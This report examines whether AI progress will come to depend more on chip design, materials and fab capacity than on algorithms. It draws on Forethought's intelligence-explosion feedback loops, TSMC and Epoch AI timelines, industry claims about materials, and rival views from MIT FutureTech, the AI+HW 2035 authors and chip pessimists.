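# Will AI progress shift from better algorithms to better chips, materials and factories?

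## What AI progress is made of: algorithms, chips and factories

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini, use neural networks, which are mathematical models with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train a network by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting those numbers to improve its outputs. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and so does answering users' questions once the system is finished. Researchers call this arithmetic *compute* and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

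Over the past decade, AI systems improved partly because developers used more compute and partly because they found better algorithms, which produce a more capable system from the same amount of compute. Some forecasters expect the algorithmic gains to run out. AI would then improve only as fast as people can design better chips, develop new materials and manufacturing processes, and build factories. All of that is slower than writing software, and most of it happens at companies other than the AI developers. This report calls this change in the main source of progress *the shift*.

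### How the factors multiply

The compute used in a training run equals the training time multiplied by the number of processors, their peak speed and their utilisation (the share of the time that they spend calculating rather than waiting for data), according to a 2023 essay in Asterisk. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives realistic numbers. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that came out in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. A thousand of them, running for two months at 30% utilisation, do around 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

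Over several years, the number of chips depends on how much money developers spend, and the output of each depends on what a dollar of hardware buys. Better algorithms then stretch the result further. Forecasters combine all this into one quantity:

**effective compute = spending × chip performance per dollar × algorithmic efficiency**

Spending here means money for chips. Chip performance per dollar is the calculating speed a dollar of hardware buys. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If last year's method needed 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to reach a certain test score and this year's needs 10<sup>24</sup>, efficiency has tripled. People in this debate use "algorithm" loosely. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) counts as software the training algorithms, improvements made after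 the main training run, better ways to use compute while a model answers, artificial training data, and anything else that needs no extra compute.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory doubles its budget and buys twice as many chips, each of which costs the same as an old one but works 1.5 times as fast. Its researchers also find an algorithm that needs a third of the compute. Effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9, of which the chips contribute a factor of 3 and the algorithm another 3. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes software gains like this one as acting as if the fleet of chips had grown. On *fixed hardware*, meaning a constant stock of chips of constant quality, the laboratory would have gained only the factor of 3 from the algorithm.

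Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, multiply recent trends in the same way and get growth of about tenfold a year. They call this figure conservative and attach many caveats to it.

The formula is a simplified accounting that treats the factors as independent, although new chips can enable new algorithms suited to them, and researchers need compute to test algorithms. Effective compute is also different from capability. Genewein and colleagues point out that if each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by a constant factor, then exponential growth in effective compute produces only linear growth in capability.

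Factories affect the formula indirectly, through the price and supply of chips. Doubling the budget doubles the number of chips only if factories can make the extra ones. When factories are at full capacity, extra spending mostly raises the price, so performance per dollar falls even though the chips are as good as before.

### How an AI chip comes to exist

**Design.** Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI chips. Most designers are "fabless", meaning they own no factory. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the think tank IAPS, engineers first decide what the chip should do, then write an abstract model of its logic, then use specialised software to turn the model into a physical layout. Along the way they simulate the chip and check parts of the logic with formal proofs. They design for one *process node*, a generation of manufacturing technology with a name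 like "3 nanometre" (3 nm), using a kit of data and rules from the factory.

IAPS puts the design time for a leading AI chip at a year or longer. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) says that chip development in general can take over two years and cost more than $100 million. OpenAI says that its Jalapeño chip, developed with the chip company Broadcom, went from initial design to "tape-out" (the handover of the finished layout to the manufacturer) in nine months, partly thanks to OpenAI's own models. This is the company's own claim, reported by the analyst firm Futurum. Tape-out also comes well before large-scale use, and deployment begins only at the end of 2026.

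**Materials and masks.** Suppliers grow very pure silicon in furnaces, slice it into wafers, usually 300 mm across, and polish them. Mask makers turn the designer's layout into photomasks, which work like stencils. Chemical companies supply the liquids and gases used in the later steps.

**Fabrication.** The wafers go to a fabrication plant, or *fab*. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, runs the fabs that matter most for AI. The central step is lithography. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and project the mask's pattern onto it with ultraviolet light. Developing the coating leaves gaps, and etching removes the material under them. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, from machines built by the Dutch company ASML. Between rounds of printing, other machines deposit new layers, fire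 in atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and clean it. After making the transistors (the chip's tiny switches), the fab adds metal wiring on top in much the same way. The process has hundreds of steps, and a contaminant at any of them can ruin a chip.

**Packaging.** The packaging plant, which may belong to TSMC or to a specialist, cuts the wafer into chips and tests them. An AI processor needs memory close by because it can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply data. Memory makers such as SK Hynix stack memory chips into *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM). *Advanced packaging* places these stacks beside the processor on a base with very fine wiring, so that the parts work as one device. An H100 has up to six stacks. Designers can't put the processor and all its memory on one piece of silicon because the two need very different manufacturing processes,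 according to Stanford University.

How long does all this take once a design exists? A supply-chain analysis by Epoch AI, a research group, places fabrication of the processor roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging roughly 8 weeks before. (Epoch AI's *FAQ* on its component data assumes 12 weeks for the processor, so treat these as rough.)

**Installation.** Server makers mount the chips in racks, and cloud companies or AI developers put the racks in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. Building a data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips usually takes one to two years. For data centres with a power capacity of one gigawatt (about the output of a large nuclear reactor), Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction.

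Getting power to a data center can take longer than constructing the building. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites an average wait for power of four years in the United States, compared with 18 to 24 months to build the shell. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since the first is a national average and the second describes a few extremely well-funded projects.

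### Three things called "hardware progress"

Davidson and colleagues divide hardware progress into *chip technology*, the quality of chips, and *chip production*, the quantity made. Quality needs to be divided further into design and manufacturing process, because improvements in each reach data centres at very different speeds.

A designer can improve a chip without any change to the factory. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, and their Blackwell successors both use versions of TSMC's "4N" process, according to Epoch AI, so little of Blackwell's improvement over Hopper can have come from smaller transistors. Design gains like this spread fairly quickly. Davidson and colleagues say that a fab can begin printing a new design within weeks, though they estimate that matching the existing stock of AI chips would take about a year of output. Software gains spread faster, since they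 estimate that training a new leading model takes around three months.

Better processes and materials take more patience. During TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the company's N2 process had entered high-volume manufacturing in the last quarter of 2025, and that its next full step, A14, would do so in 2028. Compared with N2, A14 should run 10 to 15% faster at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, and fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area. That is two to three years' wait for gains that sound modest next to a tripling of algorithmic efficiency, although a designer can add improvements of its own on top. (The node names are no guide to the size of a step. They once gave the width of the smallest feature on the chip, and Stanford University now describes them as marketing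 labels.)

Process gains are slow because they require new equipment. If ASML improves its lithography machine, it must build the new machine and a fab must install it before anyone can print a better chip. New materials can take even longer. The 2023 essay in Asterisk mentions a team at Tsinghua University that claimed to have made a 0.34 nm transistor from graphene and molybdenum disulfide, but adds that making one transistor in a laboratory is very different from mass-producing chips with hundreds of billions of them. Davidson and colleagues think basic materials science contributes less to chip progress than research on chip design and lithography, which matters if the shift depends on new materials.

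Building more factories raises the world's stock of compute even if the chips don't improve. TSMC's 3 nm process has been in volume production since late 2022. The company used to stop adding capacity to a node once it had reached its capacity target, but AI demand has led it to plan volume production at three more 3 nm fabs: one in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the second half, and one in Japan in 2028.

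Wei said in April 2026 that a chipmaker needs two to three years to build a fab and another one to two to begin mass production, according to Focus Taiwan. This fits with Epoch AI's estimate of four to five years for a new leading-edge fab. Re-equipping an existing fab takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months waiting for machinery.

AI chip production is sometimes limited by memory or packaging rather than by processor fabs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of the main type of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. Another processor fab would therefore have done little for AI that year, while another packaging line would have helped a good deal. By April 2026 processors were also in short supply, and Wei called TSMC's supply "very tight".

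The categories overlap. A process improvement that cuts defects gives more working chips from the same fab, so work on quality also raises quantity. TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips, which both upgrades the technology and adds 3 nm capacity.

### What the claim says

The forecast of a shift is really three claims, and people often argue for one of them as though it carried the others:

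1. Algorithmic gains on fixed hardware run out.
2. Chip technology, including new materials, then becomes the main source of gains.
3. This changes how fast AI improves, and who controls the improvement.

Davidson and colleagues describe something close to the first two. They expect anyone in a hurry to use up the quickest software improvements first, then turn to whatever has the next-shortest delay, such as a chip design that doesn't require refitting factories. But they expect software to keep contributing after that, partly because better chips make new software improvements possible.

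Any of the claims can fail while another holds. If algorithms stall, developers might buy far more chips of the current kind, in which case factories and money would drive progress rather than chip technology. Chips might also stall. Chip technology could take the lead even while algorithms were still improving, if chip progress sped up. Control over AI could also shift without a change in pace. If better chips arrived as fast as better algorithms used to, AI would improve at the old rate, but the companies that own the designs, the lithography machines and the fabs would have more say over it.

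The answer also depends a good deal on what it means for better algorithms to "run out", which has at least three meanings. It can mean reaching a hard limit, the minimum amount of compute that a task requires with any algorithm. It can mean diminishing returns, where better algorithms still exist but each further doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last. Or it can mean only that algorithms improve more slowly than chips do. Each meaning requires different evidence. For example, showing that today's algorithms are far from any theoretical minimum is evidence against a hard limit but tells us very little about diminishing returns, since researchers may stop finding improvements long before they reach that minimum.

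In the weakest sense, a shift only requires chips to start improving faster than algorithms, but even that would take a large change. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has recently grown by a factor of about 3 a year, and compute per dollar by about 1.5. If chips keep improving at that rate, annual growth in algorithmic efficiency would have to fall from a factor of about 3 to less than 1.5.

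## The case that algorithms run out and chips take over

The most developed argument for a shift comes from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Davidson and colleagues published through the research organisation Forethought. They consider what happens to AI progress once AI systems do the research themselves. Better AI would do better research, which would produce better AI again, and progress might become very fast. This is called an *intelligence explosion*. The classic version involves only software. Davidson and colleagues add chips and factories, and the shift follows from how long software, chips and factories each take to improve.

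### Three feedback loops

In the *software* loop, AI systems take over the work of researchers and engineers at companies such as OpenAI. They find better algorithms, the company uses these to train a better system, and that system starts the next round. The main delay is training a leading model, which takes about three months. Later improvements, such as fine-tuning (a short extra round of training for particular tasks), take much less time.

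In the *chip technology* loop, AI systems take over the thinking work in the research departments of Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and similar companies, and existing factories make the better chips they design. These chips help even if the software doesn't change. A developer can use them to train a larger system or to run more copies of the current one, and running more copies that do research is like hiring more researchers. This larger workforce then designs the next chips.

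The main delay here is the year or so that fabs would need to make as many new chips as already exist. Davidson and colleagues base this estimate on Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which had been doubling about once a year. If output doubles every year, each year's output roughly equals all previous output combined. If production stopped growing, it would take about 17 months to match the existing stock. A developer could get enough new chips for its largest training run sooner if a bigger share of the supply went to such runs.

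In the *chip production* loop, robots mine the raw materials, build the chip factories and run them. More factories make more chips. Developers use these chips to train better AI systems, which design better robots. This loop has the longest delay because new factories take years to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the work in the same order, starting with software, then chip technology, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI developers can watch their own staff do it and generate whatever training data they need. Chip research is harder to automate. Much of the know-how passes from master to apprentice inside companies that don't develop AI, so AI developers have less data to train on. The tasks are also more varied, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics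 has been one of the slower areas of AI.

Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* adds that AI would gradually take over the tasks within each loop, so chip work could be partly automated while people were still doing some of the software work.

### Shortest delay first

Someone who wants AI to improve quickly would work through these sources from the shortest delay to the longest. Davidson and colleagues expect the move from software to chips to come as software improvements "run out". They also expect efforts to shorten the remaining delays, for example by inventing a faster way to build a factory.

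Chips can overtake algorithms as the main source of progress even if software is nowhere near a hard limit. At Genewein and colleagues' growth rates (a factor of 3 a year for algorithms and 1.5 for chips), a three-month training cycle brings a gain of about 32% from algorithms and 11% from chips. If research gets harder and the algorithmic gain per cycle falls to 10%, chips contribute more, even though algorithms are still improving by 46% a year.

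The same kind of arithmetic shows that delay alone doesn't determine which kind of improvement comes first. If a new chip doubles performance after a year, it beats four software cycles over the same year that gain 15% each, which multiply performance by about 1.75. The gain per month matters more to someone in a hurry, and a slow improvement can have the higher monthly gain if it is large enough.

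Nobody plans AI progress as a whole. Nvidia designs new chips whether or not OpenAI's researchers still have ideas for better algorithms. But the kind of research that contributes most can change, and so can where companies invest.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that algorithms will "run out". Davidson and colleagues estimate, with large uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before it meets physical limits, compared with about a million times for chip technology, which would leave software more room to improve. An early shift would therefore have to come from diminishing returns, with each new generation of AI researchers improving too little on the last to make up for the growing difficulty of the work. They think the software loop, in which AI improves the software that AI runs on, is about as likely as not to overcome this and speed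 up over time. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), which they describe as a rough research note, gives the fuller analysis.

People who don't expect a shift can accept the argument about delays. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also contrasts quick software improvements with the "years-long manufacturing and construction cycles" of hardware, as a reason to focus on an explosion driven by software alone. Davidson himself co-wrote Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which says that if such an explosion is possible, hardware constraints won't keep AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. Long hardware delays can therefore support either conclusion, because everyone has to wait for chips if software stalls, but if software keeps improving,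 the chips may arrive too late to matter much.

### Gradual, bumpy and rapid

Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible, without saying how likely each one is.

The "bumpy" scenario contains the clearest shift from algorithms to hardware. The software loop accelerates, then slows down once algorithms have become about 1,000 times more efficient. Davidson and colleagues equate a thousandfold increase in effective compute with one jump in capability like that from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4. Algorithms would need a little over six years to improve that much at the recent rate of a tripling a year, but in this scenario they do it quickly. Further progress then has to wait for hardware. It restarts somewhat slowly and eventually becomes extremely fast.

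In the bumpy scenario, software progress slows only after a large gain. The AI systems that then turn to chip research are far better than the ones that started on software, so today's pace of chip development may be a poor guide to what they could do. The scenario also leaves open whether the second phase is led by better chips or by robots building many more factories. If it is led by robots building factories, chip production rather than chip technology would have taken over from software.

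In the "gradual" scenario, better software and chips aren't enough to make progress accelerate without robots and factories as well. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up over the years as the whole industrial system expands. This is a shift of sorts, because the acceleration depends on chip production, but it can happen even if algorithms keep improving at a healthy rate.

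In the "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. During that time, AI finds much faster ways to make chips and build factories, so hardware is already improving quickly when software levels off. Hardware then replaces algorithms as the main source of progress, with no visible slowdown in AI capabilities. The first two of the forecast's three claims could therefore hold in this scenario without the third, that the pace of progress will change.

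### New chips reopen room for software

Even in the bumpy scenario, saying that chips "take over" is a little misleading, because software keeps contributing. Davidson and colleagues expect better chips to restart software progress even if it has levelled off, because new chip designs and more compute both allow new algorithms suited to them.

This makes it harder to say whether a shift has happened. Suppose algorithms have stalled completely. A new chip then doubles performance, and researchers gain another factor of 1.5 by using one of its features, so effective compute triples. The usual accounting credits chips with a factor of 2 and algorithms with a factor of 1.5, so algorithms still seem to be improving, and the two contributions look fairly balanced. But the whole gain depended on the new chip, and a company that wants more progress has to rely on chipmakers.

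Davidson and colleagues don't estimate how much further software progress a new chip would allow. They say that algorithms adapted to new hardware currently seem to matter less than new training runs and improvements made after training. This suggests that the gains from tailoring software to a particular chip design may be fairly minor. The extra compute from new chips may matter more, since it lets researchers try more ideas of every kind.

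### The materials race

For decades chipmakers improved their products mainly by shrinking transistors. In 2026 several chip industry executives said that this is no longer enough and that materials now determine how good a chip is.

Prabu Raja, who heads the semiconductor products group at Applied Materials (2026), said in April that shrinking by lithography alone is "no longer sufficient" and that materials increasingly determine performance and power use in the most advanced chips. He was launching two machines for making *gate-all-around* transistors, in which the gate that switches the current on and off wraps around several thin sheets of silicon. One of the machines deposits layers of metal between the sheets, which are about 10 nm apart. If a layer is uneven or has gaps, the transistors don't all switch the same way.

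The claim has a lot of money behind it as well as engineering. Applied Materials, the biggest American producer of chipmaking machinery, expects its revenue to double over the next few years, according to The Business Times' *Applied Materials will double sales, not headcount, thanks to AI*.

Two executives of the German company Merck, which supplies chipmakers with gases and other chemicals, have said much the same. Kim Woo-kyu, the head of Merck Korea, calls materials "decisive factors" in a chip's performance and efficiency in The Korea Herald's *Chip complexity to fuel materials surge, says Merck Korea chief*. Katherine Dei Cas makes a narrower point in The Korea Times' *Materials innovation key to keeping up with chip progress* (2026). She says that materials become critical in advanced packaging, where the connections between chips largely determine how well the whole device works.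 (The statement in that article that shrinking is reaching its limits is the newspaper's, not hers.)

Merck is building a plant in South Korea to make compounds of molybdenum, a metal that can replace tungsten in some of a chip's tiny connections because it has lower electrical resistance at that scale. The compound is awkward to use because it is solid at room temperature, so Merck has to heat it to 175°C to deliver it to the chipmaking machines. Kim told The Korea Herald that the first target is flash memory, which is used for long-term storage. He expects processors and working memory to follow once customers have experience with the material and have confirmed that it helps. So even a material that a supplier is ready to sell may take a while to reach the main parts of an AI chip.

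The phrase "materials race" comes from Kuo (2026), *Why Geckos bets materials, not chips, will decide the next AI performance*, an interview with Geckos chairman Shen Tsung-huan. He says that gains in AI computing power increasingly depend on how well materials conduct heat and carry high-frequency signals. In TechRadar's *The future of chips*, the chief executive of Atomera, which develops materials technology for chips, writes that conventional scaling has "reached its limits" for older transistor designs. But he presents gate-all-around transistors as the industry's way forward, and the benefits he claims for advanced materials include about 10% more current from the same area. A gain of that size is useful, but it could hardly replace algorithmic progress that triples efficiency every year.

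Most of these people sell materials or the machines that apply them. Nvidia, which mainly sells processors, makes the same claim about materials in *Advancing Semiconductor Innovation Across Materials Engineering and Manufacturing*. However, that article describes a joint project with Applied Materials and promotes Nvidia's own processors and software for simulating materials.

A chipmaker's account is more credible, since it has to pay for the materials. 황 (2026), in *삼성전자 "AI 반도체 미세화, 다시 소재로"⋯유전체·신소재 중요성 커져*, reports on a speech by Koo Bong-jin, a senior engineer at Samsung Electronics, to the Korean Ceramic Society in October. Koo said that copper, the usual metal for a chip's wiring, stops being the best choice when the wires are only 10 nm wide. Samsung is considering ruthenium and other metals instead, but it would have to form them into extremely fine wires, connect them to the existing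 copper and make sure they last. Koo may have emphasized materials because the audience was made up of materials scientists, but the point about copper is specific and doesn't promote a product.

A technology review from Stanford University, which has no materials to sell, supports part of the industry's claim. It says that the cost and energy advantages of shrinking transistors "have nearly stopped". It predicts that further improvement will come from materials, but also from design and ways of integrating chips.

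None of these sources compares materials with algorithms. They describe a change within chip technology, from shrinking transistors to improving what they are made of, and they could be right about it even if algorithms remain the main source of AI progress. The change could even make chips less likely to overtake algorithms, if chipmakers have lost their easiest way of improving chips and must work harder for every gain.

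Davidson and colleagues give materials a smaller role than the executives do, but they offer no measurements to support ranking basic materials science below chip design and lithography. Basic materials science is also different from what Applied Materials sells, since a machine that deposits metal in a 2 nm transistor is much closer to manufacturing.

Davidson and colleagues argue that the slower parts of chip progress needn't hold back the rest, because AI would automate the parts with the shortest delays first and then help to shorten the longer delays. On that reasoning, chip design at Nvidia and other companies would be the first to overtake algorithms as the main source of AI progress. ASML's improvements to chipmaking machines would come later, and newly discovered materials would probably come last.

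## Three rival answers

The case for a shift makes three assumptions, each of which has critics. The first is that algorithmic gains will dwindle before software has advanced AI very far. The second is that chips can still improve a great deal. The third is that algorithms and chips are separate enough for one to keep driving progress after the other slows.

### Software goes far on its own

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out this position in a 2025 report for Forethought. Davidson also co-wrote the main case for a shift, so the two positions have a lot in common. They differ on how much AI progress happens before anyone has to wait for better chips.

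Eth and Davidson start from the moment when AI systems can do all the work of AI research. They hold hardware constant and ask whether software progress could keep speeding up by itself. They call such an acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

Their argument begins with how many automated researchers there could be. Training a leading model takes vastly more compute than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the same chips can run many copies at once. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that this number was probably in the hundreds of thousands and would reach many millions within a few years. The first automated researchers might be very inefficient. If each needed thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But they should become more efficient as the software improves.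 Eth and Davidson think the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months, and they guess that with automated researchers it might double every month or two.

They use a toy model to explain what determines whether this would last. Suppose that one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and that two papers' worth of ideas doubles efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does.

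The general version uses the *returns to research*, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Each software doubling requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>, but the workforce has doubled since the last one, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Eth and Davidson's best guess for *r* on fixed hardware is roughly 0.5 to 2, which allows either outcome.

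Even a fizzle could be fast. With *r* at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software doubles five times in 300 days, which makes it about thirty times better. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, with what AI now gains in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. On those numbers, chips could stop improving for most of a year without any obvious slowdown in AI progress, and AI would already be good enough to do its own research at the start of that year. Progress might then shift to hardware, but the most important period might already have passed.

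The first of two obvious obstacles is that researchers need chips to run experiments, and a million AI researchers would have to share the same supply of chips. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also concentrate on work that needs few large experiments, such as better prompts and tools for existing models.

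The other obstacle is training time. If each new generation needs months of training, extra researchers can't do much to shorten it. But developers could use some of their efficiency gains to train faster. If training became 30 times more efficient, they could make the run three times shorter and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful system.

Eth and Davidson conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" under their assumptions, and that nobody should be confident either way.

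Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues against such an explosion in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. AI agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together in one system. Adding agents also has diminishing returns because similar models tend to have similar ideas. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much extra processors can speed up a job. If a tenth of the job has to happen in sequence, even unlimited processors can make it only ten times faster.

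Some of Lambert's frictions come from people having to supervise the agents and decide who gets compute. Those wouldn't apply if AI had taken over the research, as Eth and Davidson assume, but the similarity of the copies would remain a problem. But Lambert mostly argues against acceleration. He expects AI to keep making research faster, and he gives no reason to think that chips would become the main source of progress.

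### Algorithms and chips improve together

Eth and Davidson concede that past gains in software came while compute was growing quickly. Researchers may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale of compute, and they would have no new scale to try if hardware stayed fixed.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) interpret the history of language models in much this way in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The researchers, most of whom work at the MIT FutureTech research group, call compute growth and algorithmic innovation "two tightly coupled forces".

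By an earlier estimate, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of this gain came from a few algorithms that save proportionally more compute as training runs get larger. Extrapolating from experiments on small models to larger ones, they attribute most of the gains they can reconstruct to two changes. One was the adoption of the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data.

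Suppose, for example, that a new algorithm cuts the compute needed for a training run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP by a factor of 2, and that this factor doubles with every tenfold increase in the size of the run. Compute for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. After five years at that rate, training runs are over a thousand times larger, and the algorithm cuts compute by a factor of about 16. On fixed hardware, the factor would have stayed at 2. Anyone tracking efficiency over time would see an eightfold gain, although nobody had a new idea after the first year.

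The choice of baseline also matters, because progress in this example looks exponential when compared with the old algorithm but is zero when compared with the new one.

If this is right, the formula that multiplies spending, chip performance and algorithmic efficiency credits algorithms with gains that also depended on compute. Economists and AI forecasters know about this problem. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, lists it as a limitation of effective compute, because a single number can't represent algorithms that help more at some scales than at others. The model still uses effective compute because it is a useful simplification.

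Gundlach and colleagues claim only that compute growth *may* explain most algorithmic progress. Even if it does, researchers still had to invent the transformer. On their reading, software could also improve a lot on fixed hardware if the stock of chips were already very large. A developer with enough chips would benefit immediately from a new algorithm that works best at large scale. But old ideas would no longer deliver the extra gains that come as compute grows.

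Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from engineering in *AI+HW 2035*. The thirty co-authors work at universities and at companies including Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI. They ask whether hardware is still the dominant driver of AI progress or whether algorithms have overtaken it, and answer that "neither alone is sufficient".

Memory is the clearest example of their reasoning. In current systems, moving data takes more energy than calculating with it. A chip designer can reduce that energy use by placing memory closer to the processor, and an algorithm designer can reduce it by writing a model that needs less data at a time. Each change makes the other more useful. Stacking processors and memory in layers allows patterns of data movement that a flat chip can't provide, but these help only if someone writes models that use them. When performance improves as a result, it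 makes little sense to ask what share came from the chip.

Chen and colleagues think this cooperation currently works badly. AI methods change in months and hardware changes over years, so chip designers have to guess what models will look like when their chips arrive. Systems in real use often run at only 5 to 20% of their capacity, and new chips frequently appear before engineers have finished tuning software for the previous generation. Chen and colleagues want AI training and use to become 1,000 times more efficient in ten years, which requires efficiency to roughly double every year. They are asking governments and companies to fund this goal, so it shouldn't count as a forecast.

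They don't expect hardware to take over. They warn against relying on hardware gains alone and say past algorithmic breakthroughs improved efficiency at least as much as hardware scaling did.

If progress needs both algorithms and chips, as this view holds, whichever improves more slowly will tend to limit the pace of progress. That would probably be chips, so the result might still look a lot like a shift from algorithms to hardware. Chen and colleagues hope to avoid this by using AI to cut the time from a hardware concept to a prototype from years to months or even weeks. They place new materials and new kinds of transistor six to ten years away, and only "if manufacturable at scale". For the next few years, the cooperation they have in mind would mainly involve chip design, memory and packaging.

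### Chips level off too

Pessimists about chips accept that algorithms and hardware are separate, but doubt that hardware has enough left to give.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for an essay contest, gives a 0.4% probability that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work, at human cost or less, by 2043. The estimate is so low partly because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected only modest progress in chips. Sanders had studied possible replacements for the transistor during his doctorate and worked at OpenAI.

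They began with the three years between Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, when computing speed per dollar rose by a factor of about 2.1, or 27% a year. Fifteen more years at that rate would give about a 38-fold gain. They stopped at fifteen years to leave five for mass production. Allowing for uncertainty, they gave a 98% chance of at least a tenfold gain, 48% of at least a hundredfold gain, and 8% of at least a thousandfold gain.

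Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected most of this to come from design. They split the H100's speed gain over the A100 into 50% more transistors in the same area, a 40% faster clock, and 50% more calculations per transistor per clock cycle. They expected density gains to slow, since TSMC was forecasting much smaller ones than it had achieved before, and clock speed gains to slow even more, because physical limits had kept clock speeds in roughly the same range since the mid-2000s.

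That leaves design, where a 50% gain every three years would compound to about sevenfold in fifteen years. They weren't sure that even this would last. The H100 used around 80,000 transistors for each calculation it could do per clock tick, so there seemed to be room for improvement. But Google's specialised AI chip was about as efficient as Nvidia's A100, which might mean that both companies had already found most of the good ideas.

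Later events fit the forecast that design would matter more than transistor density. TSMC's next full process generation after N2 should raise density by only about 20%, and smaller transistors can account for little of Blackwell's improvement over Hopper.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave less than a 1% chance that a better alternative to the silicon transistor would be in use at global scale by 2043. They argued that sales of each generation of silicon transistors paid for the next, and that a newcomer can't do the same because nobody will buy expensive, inferior transistors while it catches up. They also cited Sri Samavedam of Imec, a Belgian chip research centre, who said that a concept usually takes about 20 years to get from a demonstration to manufacturing. By that measure, anything that could matter in 2043 should already have worked in a laboratory by 2023. They thought AIs doing the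 research would face the same difficulties as human researchers.

All this makes them pessimistic about AI by 2043, but they are almost certain that if cheap human-level AI does arrive by then, better algorithms will be the main reason. That is close to the opposite of a shift towards chips, materials and factories. They estimated that human-level AI would have to become about 100,000 times cheaper to run. In their most plausible path to that, chips contribute a factor of 10 to 100, and the rest comes from AI needing far less computation than they think the human brain performs.

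A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum criticized the essay at length under *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. The commenter thought the estimate of the brain's computation was far too high, since it implied that GPT-3 should behave like a brain with about 1,000 neurons. The commenter also objected to multiplying ten probabilities, because unexpectedly good progress in one area can make up for poor progress in another. Sanders replied that they didn't believe the claim about GPT-3, and that each probability already assumed success in the earlier steps.

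These objections mostly concern how much computation AI needs and don't challenge the chip forecast. But the commenter also remarked that thousandfold algorithmic improvements over 20 years seem common, and that AI able to do research would speed up everything else. That is essentially Eth and Davidson's argument. In a separate comment, Sanders gives a reason to doubt it. He says the slow part of learning is the cycle of putting a system to work, collecting data from what happens, training on it and starting again, rather than the training runs themselves. If so, shorter training runs would help less than Eth and Davidson hope.

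*Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, an essay on the Substack newsletter Splitting Infinity, predicts that the real cost of useful computing will flatten out in perhaps 30 years, after engineers have tried everything worth trying. The chip industry has already explored many options. For example, it has twice considered and rejected X-rays for printing chips. The author also doubts that any unconventional technology will replace today's chips, but considers optical computing the most promising candidate.

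The author sees memory as the main constraint on AI chips. Designers can stack more layers of it beside the processor, but each layer costs more and sits further away. After that, they could put the arithmetic inside the memory. The author is "kind of out of ideas at the design level" beyond this step, though decades of small improvements would remain. AI tools would help only a little. Google's system for laying out its own AI chips reportedly shortened the wiring on one of them by 6.2%, a useful gain but the kind a company gets only once.

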